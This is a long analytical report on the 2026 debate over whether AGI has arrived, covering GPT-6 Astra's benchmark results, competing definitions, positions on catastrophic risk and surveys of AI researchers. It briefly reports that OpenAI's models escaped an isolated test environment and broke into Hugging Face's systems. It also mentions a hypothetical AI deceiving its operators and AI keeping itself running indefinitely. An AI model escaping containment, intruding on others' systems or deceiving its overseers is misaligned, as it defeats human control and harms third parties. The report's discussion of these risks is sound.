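Philosophers responded quickly in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss a demand for physical abilities as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin raised the old objection to the Turing test that a gigantic table storing an answer to every possible question would behave perfectly but understand nothing. On this view, how a machine produces an answer matters as well as the answer itself.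 The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises Chen and colleagues for sliding from "general intelligence" to the technical term AGI.

*Nature* also printed a short reply by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, who later expanded it. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accuse Chen and colleagues of changing the definition of AGI. They argue that the term originally meant coping reliably with unfamiliar situations, which benchmarks can't show. They describe an experiment in which language models and people rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often agreed, but people were cautious when they had little evidence, whereas the models were still confident.

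Their remarks on mathematics have dated quickly. They dismissed AI proofs of open problems as rapid searches through known techniques, partly because some of the problems were obscure. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark. Their point about reliability has held up better. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only about 70 minutes at 80%.

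OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* reports that Brockman also conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". Soon afterwards Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and both had a commercial interest in whether it had arrived.

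The AGI Society, which runs the annual AGI conference, published a comparison of Astra with existing criteria for AGI a week after the launch. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. The society found evidence of progress in several abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence, but noted that nobody had directly tested Astra on others. Astra's scores were uneven. Apart from FrontierMath, it got 72.6% on a test of using a computer, 59.3% on a set of long tasks for AI agents and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. The society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game and for a test of whether a machine can create something its designers can't explain.

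The society also warned against adding together the achievements of different systems. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a proof on a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A stronger internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The proof is better evidence of what OpenAI can build than of whether Astra, by itself, is an AGI.

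Astra's most widely reported result came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games with no instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the aim. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with another. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the other also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at several levels of reasoning effort, and the two scores come from different levels. At the level that produced 99.9%, Astra scored only 54.8% with the standard harness.

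The right figure depends on the comparison. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and the previous OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on it. In *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that its own launch story wrongly compared that 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%. But people playing the games remember what they were just thinking, so the second harness may be fairer for comparing Astra with people. Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, still said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the computer scientist Toby Walsh said that the games measure only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for it.

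The answer depends on the definition, even for people who agree on the scores.

| Standard | What it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | A wide range of abilities | Met by 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues | Almost all human cognitive tasks, judged by behaviour | Met before Astra |
| Morris and colleagues, "Competent AGI" | The median skilled adult's standard on most cognitive tasks | Not met in early 2026; no agreed test |
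| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% across ten abilities | 57% for GPT-5 in 2025 |
| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | Not shown |
| Chollet | No tasks left that are easy for people but impossible for AI | Not shown |

The "Competent AGI" entry follows Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, which found that systems in early 2026 were superhuman at recalling information but still belonged in the Emerging category. As for OpenAI's own definition, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that the company published no Astra result for GDPval, its test of professional work. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* declares that AGI is here, but it uses a looser standard. Its first stage of AGI has to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision, which most of the researchers above would call narrow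 AI.

Some of the people who popularized the term want more than any of these tests measure. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should learn better than people do, from far less reading. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, said it only did faster what he could do himself.

### Objections to the word and objections to the research

Some of the critics' complaints would disappear if everyone stopped saying "AGI". Researchers would have to name the ability they meant, which would weaken the illusion of consensus and make headlines about a new era harder to write. The word has also had contractual force. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to recognise AGI only when OpenAI's systems could earn at least $100 billion in profit. According to Huxiu, the companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed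 term, and Brockman told reporters that the word now stands for something closer to a mission or a spirit. OpenAI could make the contract change without changing its research.

Most of the other complaints would still apply if researchers used different terms. Test questions would still leak into training data, and companies would still own most of the computing power. Engineers would still struggle to test a chatbot that people use for tasks as different as filing tax returns and coping with grief. Altmeyer's objection applies to any claim that a pattern inside a model proves understanding, even if the claim is only about "reasoning" or "world models". These criticisms can't be resolved by defining terms better, though they might be by better experiments, disclosure and regulation.

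The objection that machines only imitate intelligence belongs to neither group. It concerns the nature of a machine, whereas Morris and colleagues deliberately define AGI by capabilities. Maudlin's giant table may understand nothing, but any correct instructions it held for making a dangerous virus would be as dangerous as instructions from someone who understood them. A reader can therefore accept his argument in full and still worry about catastrophe.

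### Where each side stands on catastrophic risk

Morris and colleagues link different risks to different levels of AGI. Below the Expert level, they expect harm to come mainly from how people use AI, and at the Expert level they expect job losses. They think existential risk is most likely to become a concern at the two highest levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them in pursuit of a badly specified goal. They lean towards including dangerous abilities, such as deception and advanced biochemistry, in any AGI benchmark, though they recognise that malicious developers could use a public test as a target. The paper is some support for the premise explanation, since its focus on AGI brought a discussion of extinction into ICML's proceedings. That discussion is a few sentences long and appears alongside risks such as losing skills and trusting machines too much.

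Many of the people behind the 2025 definition have worried publicly about catastrophe for years. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the 2023 statement on extinction, and his co-authors include Bengio and Omohundro. They nevertheless treat the danger as separate from AGI. They list AI that could engineer a pandemic, attack power grids, keep itself running indefinitely or do all AI research without people, and they say such systems could come before or after AGI. By this reasoning, a machine that scored 60% could still cause a disaster, and a government that waited for 100% might act too late.

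Chen and colleagues accept the term AGI but give the reader little reason to fear it. They count an oracle with no goals as AGI, and they believe AGI has been here for some time. Someone who agrees with them might conclude that AGI's arrival was less dangerous than the warnings suggested. Accepting the term could then lower concern about catastrophe, which the premise explanation doesn't predict.

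Among the critics, Gebru and Torres reject the risk arguments most completely. They trace the pursuit of AGI to a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, and trace those movements to eugenics. In their view, the companies racing to build AGI and many of the people warning about extinction share this inheritance, and talk of "safety" helps both avoid responsibility for harm to people now. Because this objection concerns the field's history and funding, a safety researcher can't answer it by leaving "AGI" out of a paper. However, where an idea came from doesn't settle whether a powerful system could escape control.

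Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the risk argument itself. They regard a catastrophe from a misaligned superintelligence as speculative, expect slow adoption to leave time for ordinary safeguards, and prefer policies that help society withstand many kinds of shock. In a 2023 public debate against Bengio, Mitchell argued against the claim that AI is an existential threat. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues take no clear position on the risk. They distrust dystopian stories about AGI as much as utopian ones, but they call for specific goals, which would favour a paper on whether a model can help make a pathogen over one on the dangers of AGI in general.

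Gary Marcus rejects the claims about AGI but still worries about the risks of AI. He co-wrote the 2025 definition and the reply in *Nature*, and signed the 2023 letter that called for a pause in training. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on the day of Astra's launch, he wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI. He also wrote, "I doubt the world is ready," and complained that nobody outside OpenAI knew how the system worked or what new risks it might bring.

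There was already a reason for concern that did not depend on how AGI is defined. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models escaped from an isolated environment during testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

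## Forecasting surveys: when researchers expect human-level AI and how likely they think disaster is

Surveys can reach researchers who stay quiet about AGI or its dangers, as well as those who write position papers or sign open letters. Because anonymous answers don't put anyone's reputation at risk, surveys are a better guide to what researchers believe than to what they would say in front of colleagues.

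Goertzel co-wrote a paper on one of the earliest surveys, from 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, philosophers at Oxford, polled experts in 2012 and 2013 to find out how opinion was distributed. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they explain that some people expected very capable machines within decades and feared the consequences, while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

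The best-known series since then is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that studies the future of AI, has led it since 2016.

### From individual answers to a single date

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds and compares them with 2016. The central question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents are asked to consider what will be feasible, not what people will adopt, and to ignore jobs where being human is essential, such as jury service.

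Each respondent gives three pairs of dates and probabilities. Half say how many years it will be until the chance of HLMI reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half give the chance that it will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. The analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year, and then average the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average curve reaches 50%.

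That date may not match any individual researcher's forecast. If one researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that HLMI will exist by 2047 and another thinks there is a 10% chance, the average is 50%.

| Round | Venues | Responses | Response rate | 50% date for all tasks (HLMI) | 50% date for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
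| 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The 2023 round added ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers found email addresses for 20,066 authors, but 1,607 of the addresses failed. They first offered a small group $50 each to respond and, when that group replied at a higher rate, offered the money to everyone.

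The expected date of HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in the 14 months before the 2023 survey, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. The wider choice of venues probably doesn't explain the change, because respondents from NeurIPS and ICML held very similar opinions to the full sample.

### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 1,714 people about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked another 774, chosen at random, about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation. The second group gave a date 69 years later, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was even wider in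 the two earlier rounds of the survey.

Random assignment makes it very unlikely that the two groups held different opinions, so something in the questions must have produced the gap. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several possible causes in the preprint of the 2023 results. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The word "occupation" may bring physical work to mind, or make people imagine employers adopting the machines, despite the instruction not to.

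Before giving a date for all jobs, the occupation group also had to estimate dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often chose jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date for all jobs. Grace and colleagues say they don't know which difference matters. Researchers could find out with an experiment that changes one difference at a time.

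Even within the HLMI question, wording had a large effect. Respondents asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability put a 50% chance 17 years away on average, while those asked how likely HLMI was within a given number of years put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

The task date, 2047, is the earlier of the survey's two main dates. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that writers had reported it far more widely than the occupation date. Adamczewski's own analysis merges the two questions and takes the median of individual respondents' curves instead of the mean, which gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and recommends against quoting any single year. Readers who know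 only the 2047 figure will think that researchers expect human-level machines sooner, and agree more closely, than their answers warrant.

### How likely researchers think disaster is

The survey has two kinds of question about danger. Nearly all respondents divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also answers one of three questions about extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

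| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has extremely bad effects, such as extinction | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19% | 51% |
| AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 5% | 14% | 41% |

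Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Most respondents (68%) thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The answers are somewhat inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because the first is one form of the second. Yet the median estimate was 10% for loss of control and 5% for AI advances in general. Mentioning a particular cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The numbers show that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but the difference between the two medians means very little.

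It is also unclear which disasters respondents had in mind. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace (2025) acknowledges that some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and that AI researchers often seem more worried about those. Headlines about the "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

More experienced researchers were slightly less worried. Among those with 20 years or more in their field, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. A doctoral student who writes about catastrophe could still easily get a senior reviewer who privately gives it at least a 5% chance.

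Researchers can believe in a danger from AI and still doubt the people who warn about it, or see no reason to study it yet. In a 2023 survey, 55% of those who answered a question about other people's concerns said that fears of future AI risks were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a powerful system with slightly wrong goals could do great harm. Just over half called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

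### Expected dates moved, but risk estimates did not

If the premise explanation is right, we might expect concern to rise as HLMI seems closer. AI Impacts has kept most of its survey questions almost unchanged, so the series allows a rough test of this.

The median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three rounds. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9% and the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Answers to the questions about extinction barely changed. But respondents answer the question about HLMI's effects on the assumption that it will exist, so their answers needn't depend on when they expect it.

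Support for AI safety research is a fairer test of whether shorter forecasts produced the concern. In 2016, 49% of respondents wanted society to give this research a higher priority. By 2022 the figure was 68%, although the expected date of HLMI had hardly moved. In the third round the expected date was much earlier, but support rose only to 70%. Support therefore grew most while expectations were steady, which counts against the idea that shorter forecasts were the cause, though three rounds are few and only 167 people answered the question in 2016. The survey's definition of safety research also includes work on making models understandable, which people can support without fearing a catastrophe.

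The median estimate of 5% dates from 2016, seven years before the heads of the leading companies signed the statement on extinction. The same survey asked about the argument that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly right, as in the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ICLR held its workshop on recursive self-improvement a decade after the 2016 survey. Many researchers already took these ideas seriously when hardly anyone discussed them at mainstream conferences, and later they mainly became more open about them. Goertzel had noticed the same reticence about AGI.

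Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which used the same scale, found a lower median chance of an extremely bad outcome, 2%, among 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors. The 5% figure is therefore stable within one series of surveys but not established for the field as a whole.

### A survey about AGI that does not use the term

AI Impacts asks researchers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), not AGI, so a respondent who considers AGI a marketing word can still say when machines will do every task. AI Impacts has also kept the same wording while companies redefined AGI. Both choices make the series useful for tracking expectations. It can't show whether researchers have become more willing to use the term "AGI", because they never have to choose it.

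Other writers often add the term "AGI" afterwards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists the 2047 result under AGI timelines. The substitution is reasonable, but HLMI is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI, since it includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Later papers can also present thousands of researchers who answered a question about tasks as if they had forecast AGI.

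### What the critics say and how AI Impacts answers

O'Donovan and colleagues (2026), who ran a larger survey of AI researchers from University College London, object that asking for forecasts hides the diversity of researchers' views. They also object that the forecasting survey comes from an organisation focused on existential risk.

The objection that these surveys hide the diversity of researchers' views is partly right. Grace and colleagues do publish the spread of answers, but most readers see only the average. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave full automation by 2048 a chance below 1%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. A better chart could show readers this spread, but respondents who think the question is confused would still have to give a number or skip it, and when people wrote "never", the analysts entered 100 million years.

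Grace's *FAQ*, from October 2025, defends the methods rather than the idea of forecasting. It contrasts the 15% response rate with 4% in the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, and criticises that survey's unclear explanation of how invitees were chosen. In response to the concern about affiliation, Grace notes that in 2022 AI Impacts sent invitations under different logos, including those of Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The combinations it tried got similar response rates, although Grace admits that this was not a careful experiment.

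Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also support work on existential risk, funded the survey. Grace answers the charge of slanting the results by saying that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please anyone. That is a fair answer, but an organisation's interests can also affect which questions it asks, and a group with other concerns might never have asked thousands of people about extinction.

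Most of those invited did not reply, and they may have held different opinions from those who did. Grace gives several reasons to think that worried researchers did not inflate the results.

- The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", and extinction did not come up until the third page of questions.
- About 95% of the people who answered anything reached the end, so few left when they saw the questions about risk.
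- Only about 10% said that the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs.
- People who had thought about those effects only a little, or hardly at all, gave the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment.

The last point is the most convincing, because people who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey to promote it. Women, however, replied at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia also replied less often and gave higher estimates of risk, so their lower response rate would have lowered the survey's risk estimates.

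Grace's evidence is weaker on people who refuse because they find the subject silly or harmful, the group that matters most to the taint explanation. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined the survey for their reasons, but only 12 gave them. Two included the likely consequences of such research among their reasons, and one of these two feared that long-term risks would draw attention away from present problems. Twelve replies are too few to show how common that view is among the thousands who gave no reason.

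### Percentages and odds

A more serious doubt is about what people mean by a small probability. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting competition run by an American intelligence agency. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, while the AI experts' was 3%.

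The institute also surveyed members of the public, who were college graduates largely from Britain and the United States, according to a post that Williams wrote with the institute. When they gave percentages, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the institute showed them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

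The follow-up both showed people the examples and changed the answer format, so we can't tell which caused the drop. It also didn't test AI researchers. One of the institute's employees, commenting on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, thought the wording had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less than the public, because experts mostly had opinions already and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

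Grace argues that the effect is unlikely to undermine the 5% figure. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but wanted a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave much higher figures, which are hard to explain as misstatements of tiny probabilities. Those who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher estimates than the rest. These are good arguments, but AI Impacts could easily test the effect directly by asking half of its next sample for odds, with the lightning example, and the other half for percentages.

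The institute has had trouble with its own wording too. In an early round of its expert panel, it asked members what share of the panel would eventually say that each of three descriptions best matched AI progress by 2030. It then reported the answers as the chance of each description coming true. These are different quantities. Someone who was 99% sure that 30% of the panel would choose a description would still answer "30%". Readers objected, and the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

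### Newer forecasts and how well forecasters have done

AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but its blog had not posted the results as of May 2026. The 2023 answers are therefore the latest available, and they predate most of the progress that has made AGI a current topic of discussion.

The institute's panel is more recent. Its "experts" include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, a broader group than the authors AI Impacts surveys. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports a round held in April and May 2026, in which the institute did ask about AGI by name. It defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

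The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% of 50%), and would not reach an even chance until some years later. This standard is in most respects easier than HLMI, and the panel had seen about two and a half more years of progress, but the experts' date is slightly later than the 2047 estimate for HLMI. Differences in the respondents, the wording and the way answers were combined could all have contributed to the gap.

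Who is surveyed can affect the results even more. A February 2026 poll covered 59 people in AI safety. Many people enter that field because they already think the danger is serious, so their answers can show how specialists disagree, but not how common concern is in machine learning.

Some of the forecasts can already be checked against results. In the same round, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a METR benchmark that rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best AI model could complete 1.5-hour tasks with 80% success, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, nearly matching the year-end forecast with more than seven months to go. Benjamin Todd, who scored a range of AI forecasts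 in October 2026, also found that experts had underestimated the pace of progress.

Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents expected the hardest mathematics to take AI the longest. They expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for top journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few that carry a million-dollar reward. Less than three years later, an OpenAI model produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, so the 22-year forecast, at least, now looks far too long. In 2025, the institute's panel had been divided over whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. A quarter of its experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

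Experts have apparently also expected progress on many particular skills to come sooner than it did. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about in both 2016 and 2023, respondents gave later dates for 15 in the newer surveys, even as their date for HLMI moved closer. Errors about dates also don't show that researchers underestimate the danger, because nobody can score a 5% chance of extinction the way they can score a forecast about a mathematics problem after a few years.

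### Did publishing the estimates make concern easier to express?

Grace hopes the surveys will affect the debate. The results show that some people who work in AI do worry about existential risk, though Grace writes that people have often assumed none do. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe might feel less eccentric after learning that more than a third of respondents gave an estimate at least that high. By Grace's account, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

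Writers who consider the risk serious can cite a survey estimate instead of defending their own guess. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites, among other figures, the 2023 survey's mean estimate of a 14.4% chance of human extinction or disempowerment within 100 years, and concludes that such scenarios deserve serious attention "rather than dismissal as science fiction". It describes this as the risk of extinction alone, and it gives the mean instead of the much lower median of 5%. Such citations don't show whether sceptical colleagues found the number persuasive.

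No published study shows that the surveys made anyone more willing to speak about catastrophic risk. The surveys can't show this because their respondents are anonymous and have nothing to fear from giving a high estimate. The steady median is also inconclusive, since people could become more outspoken without changing their minds. Open letters and safety papers became more common after 2016, but capable AI systems did too, which could explain the increase.

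The effect would be largest if researchers underestimated how worried their colleagues were. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist. Of those asked, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Respondents gave dates that ranged over many decades, so some of them must have misjudged their colleagues. But AI Impacts did not ask them to guess how likely other researchers thought a catastrophe was. An experimenter could show the real figures to a random half of a group of researchers, then ask everyone in the group whether they would put their own estimate in a paper or a talk under their own name.

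## Attitude surveys: whether researchers accept AGI and what worries them most

AI Impacts asked researchers for dates and probabilities. A group at University College London (UCL) instead asked researchers whether they agreed with various statements about AI, and what worried them about it. The group's paper, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 3% put existential risk first. Unlike AI Impacts, the UCL group also asked about AGI by name, so it could compare the worries of researchers who accept AGI with those of researchers who don't.

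### Who answered the UCL survey

The UCL group collected 43,325 papers that appeared on arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024 in its sections for AI, machine learning, computer vision and language processing. The papers had 165,226 authors, and the group emailed a random sample of 99,516. It offered no payment and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024.

O'Donovan and colleagues give a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished, and the group analysed responses from the 4,260 who had also ticked a consent box, about 4.3% of those invited. This is the 4% that Grace contrasts with AI Impacts' 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people interested in such questions were more likely to reply. That could have brought in extra AGI enthusiasts or extra people tired of hearing about AGI, and the data can't show which.

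The two surveys also reached different people. AI Impacts wrote to people who had published at six leading venues, while the UCL group wrote to anyone named on a suitable arXiv paper, including scientists in other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the UCL respondents worked at universities or research organisations, and three-quarters said their jobs mostly involved AI. Only 8% worked in China, probably in part because the survey was in English.

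### Acceptance of AGI depends on the question

In the UCL survey, 51% of respondents agreed that AGI "is inevitable", 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define AGI, and they warn that respondents will have understood it in different ways. The question also gave no date, as Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) points out. Respondents who agreed could have been thinking of anything from a better chatbot in five years to an artificial scientist in five hundred.

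"Inevitable" also combines two beliefs, that AGI is possible and that nobody will stop it. Someone who signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence presumably thinks it could exist, but may well hope it isn't inevitable. That person would count as a doubter in this survey. The first report on the results, UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), lists "a sense of technological inevitability" among its findings, which could describe resignation as easily as confidence.

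Members of AAAI, the mainstream AI association, answered a narrower question at about the same time. The association surveyed its community to accompany a report on the future of the field by 24 experienced researchers, whom Francesca Rossi, then its president, had chosen. AAAI (2025) received 475 responses, about 67% from academics and 53% from North America. O'Donovan and colleagues, who prefer this kind of survey to forecasting surveys, report that 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" (improving models by using more computing power, data and parameters) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

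The 51% and the 76% are compatible, because a researcher can be sure both that AGI will come one day and that today's methods won't produce it. News reports sometimes blur the difference. The Decoder, for example, presented the AAAI result as scepticism about language models, although the question covered all current approaches.

AAAI's respondents may also have been less impressed by scaling than a typical NeurIPS author. The association has always included people who work on logic and planning. Of those who answered a question about human-level reasoning, 61.8% said at least half the techniques it requires would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit facts and rules of logic. Respondents could skip topics, and only a little over 55% answered the questions on reasoning. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on about 260 people.

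AAAI's members answered the survey by early 2025 at the latest, and nobody can yet say whether their prediction was right. The loosest definitions of AGI were met before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, while the strictest still haven't been. Developers have both changed their methods and added computing power, so it is also hard to say what counts as scaling the approaches of early 2025. In the survey, 76.9% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought it very important to combine learning with reasoning techniques. OpenAI's computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof is arguably such a combination. Someone who expected AGI to need formal logic could find the proof encouraging, but an enthusiast for scaling could reply that a learned model did the hard part.

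### AAAI gives AGI a chapter

AAAI, a mainstream association, sponsored the first four AGI conferences, but other people ran them for a small community. In 2025 it published a report under its own name that gave AGI one of its 17 chapters. Three researchers from outside the report's panel contributed to that chapter: Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research; Peter Norvig of Google, who had claimed in 2023 that language models were already AGI; and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed that year's statement on extinction risk from AI.

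The association later held video discussions of selected chapters, starting with AGI. According to AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025), the speakers were Holger Hoos, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Stuart Russell. AI Impacts had asked its respondents about Russell's argument concerning powerful systems with slightly wrong goals.

Ethics and safety have a separate chapter. In the introduction, Rossi writes that AI ethics and safety, along with social good and sustainability, "have become central themes in all major AI conferences". Rossi's list doesn't include AGI, which fits the conference programmes, where safety became more common in workshop titles and AGI did not. But Rossi groups safety with causes that carry little stigma, so the remark is weak evidence of the standing of extinction as a research topic.

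### What the 3% figure measures

In the UCL survey, 3,718 people wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The researchers tried sorting the answers with software, but found the results unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One of them read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, which the team reduced to 51. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

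| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Safety (unspecified) | 1.6% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues describe the result for existential risk as a corrective to the AI safety community's focus on long-term, speculative dangers. They conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a normal technology, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. The result is good evidence that most researchers don't think about extinction first. A journalist in mid-2024 who had read only the open letters might have expected a much higher number.

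The 3% figure doesn't show how many researchers take the risk of extinction seriously, because the question allowed only one worry. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still write "fake news", which is already happening. The same group of researchers could therefore produce both the 3% and AI Impacts' much higher figures for concern about extinction.

A small share in the table doesn't show that researchers are indifferent to a worry, because with 51 categories almost any single worry will have a small share. Only 4.5% named bias, about one percentage point more than named existential risk, yet bias has been a regular subject of papers and whole conferences for years.

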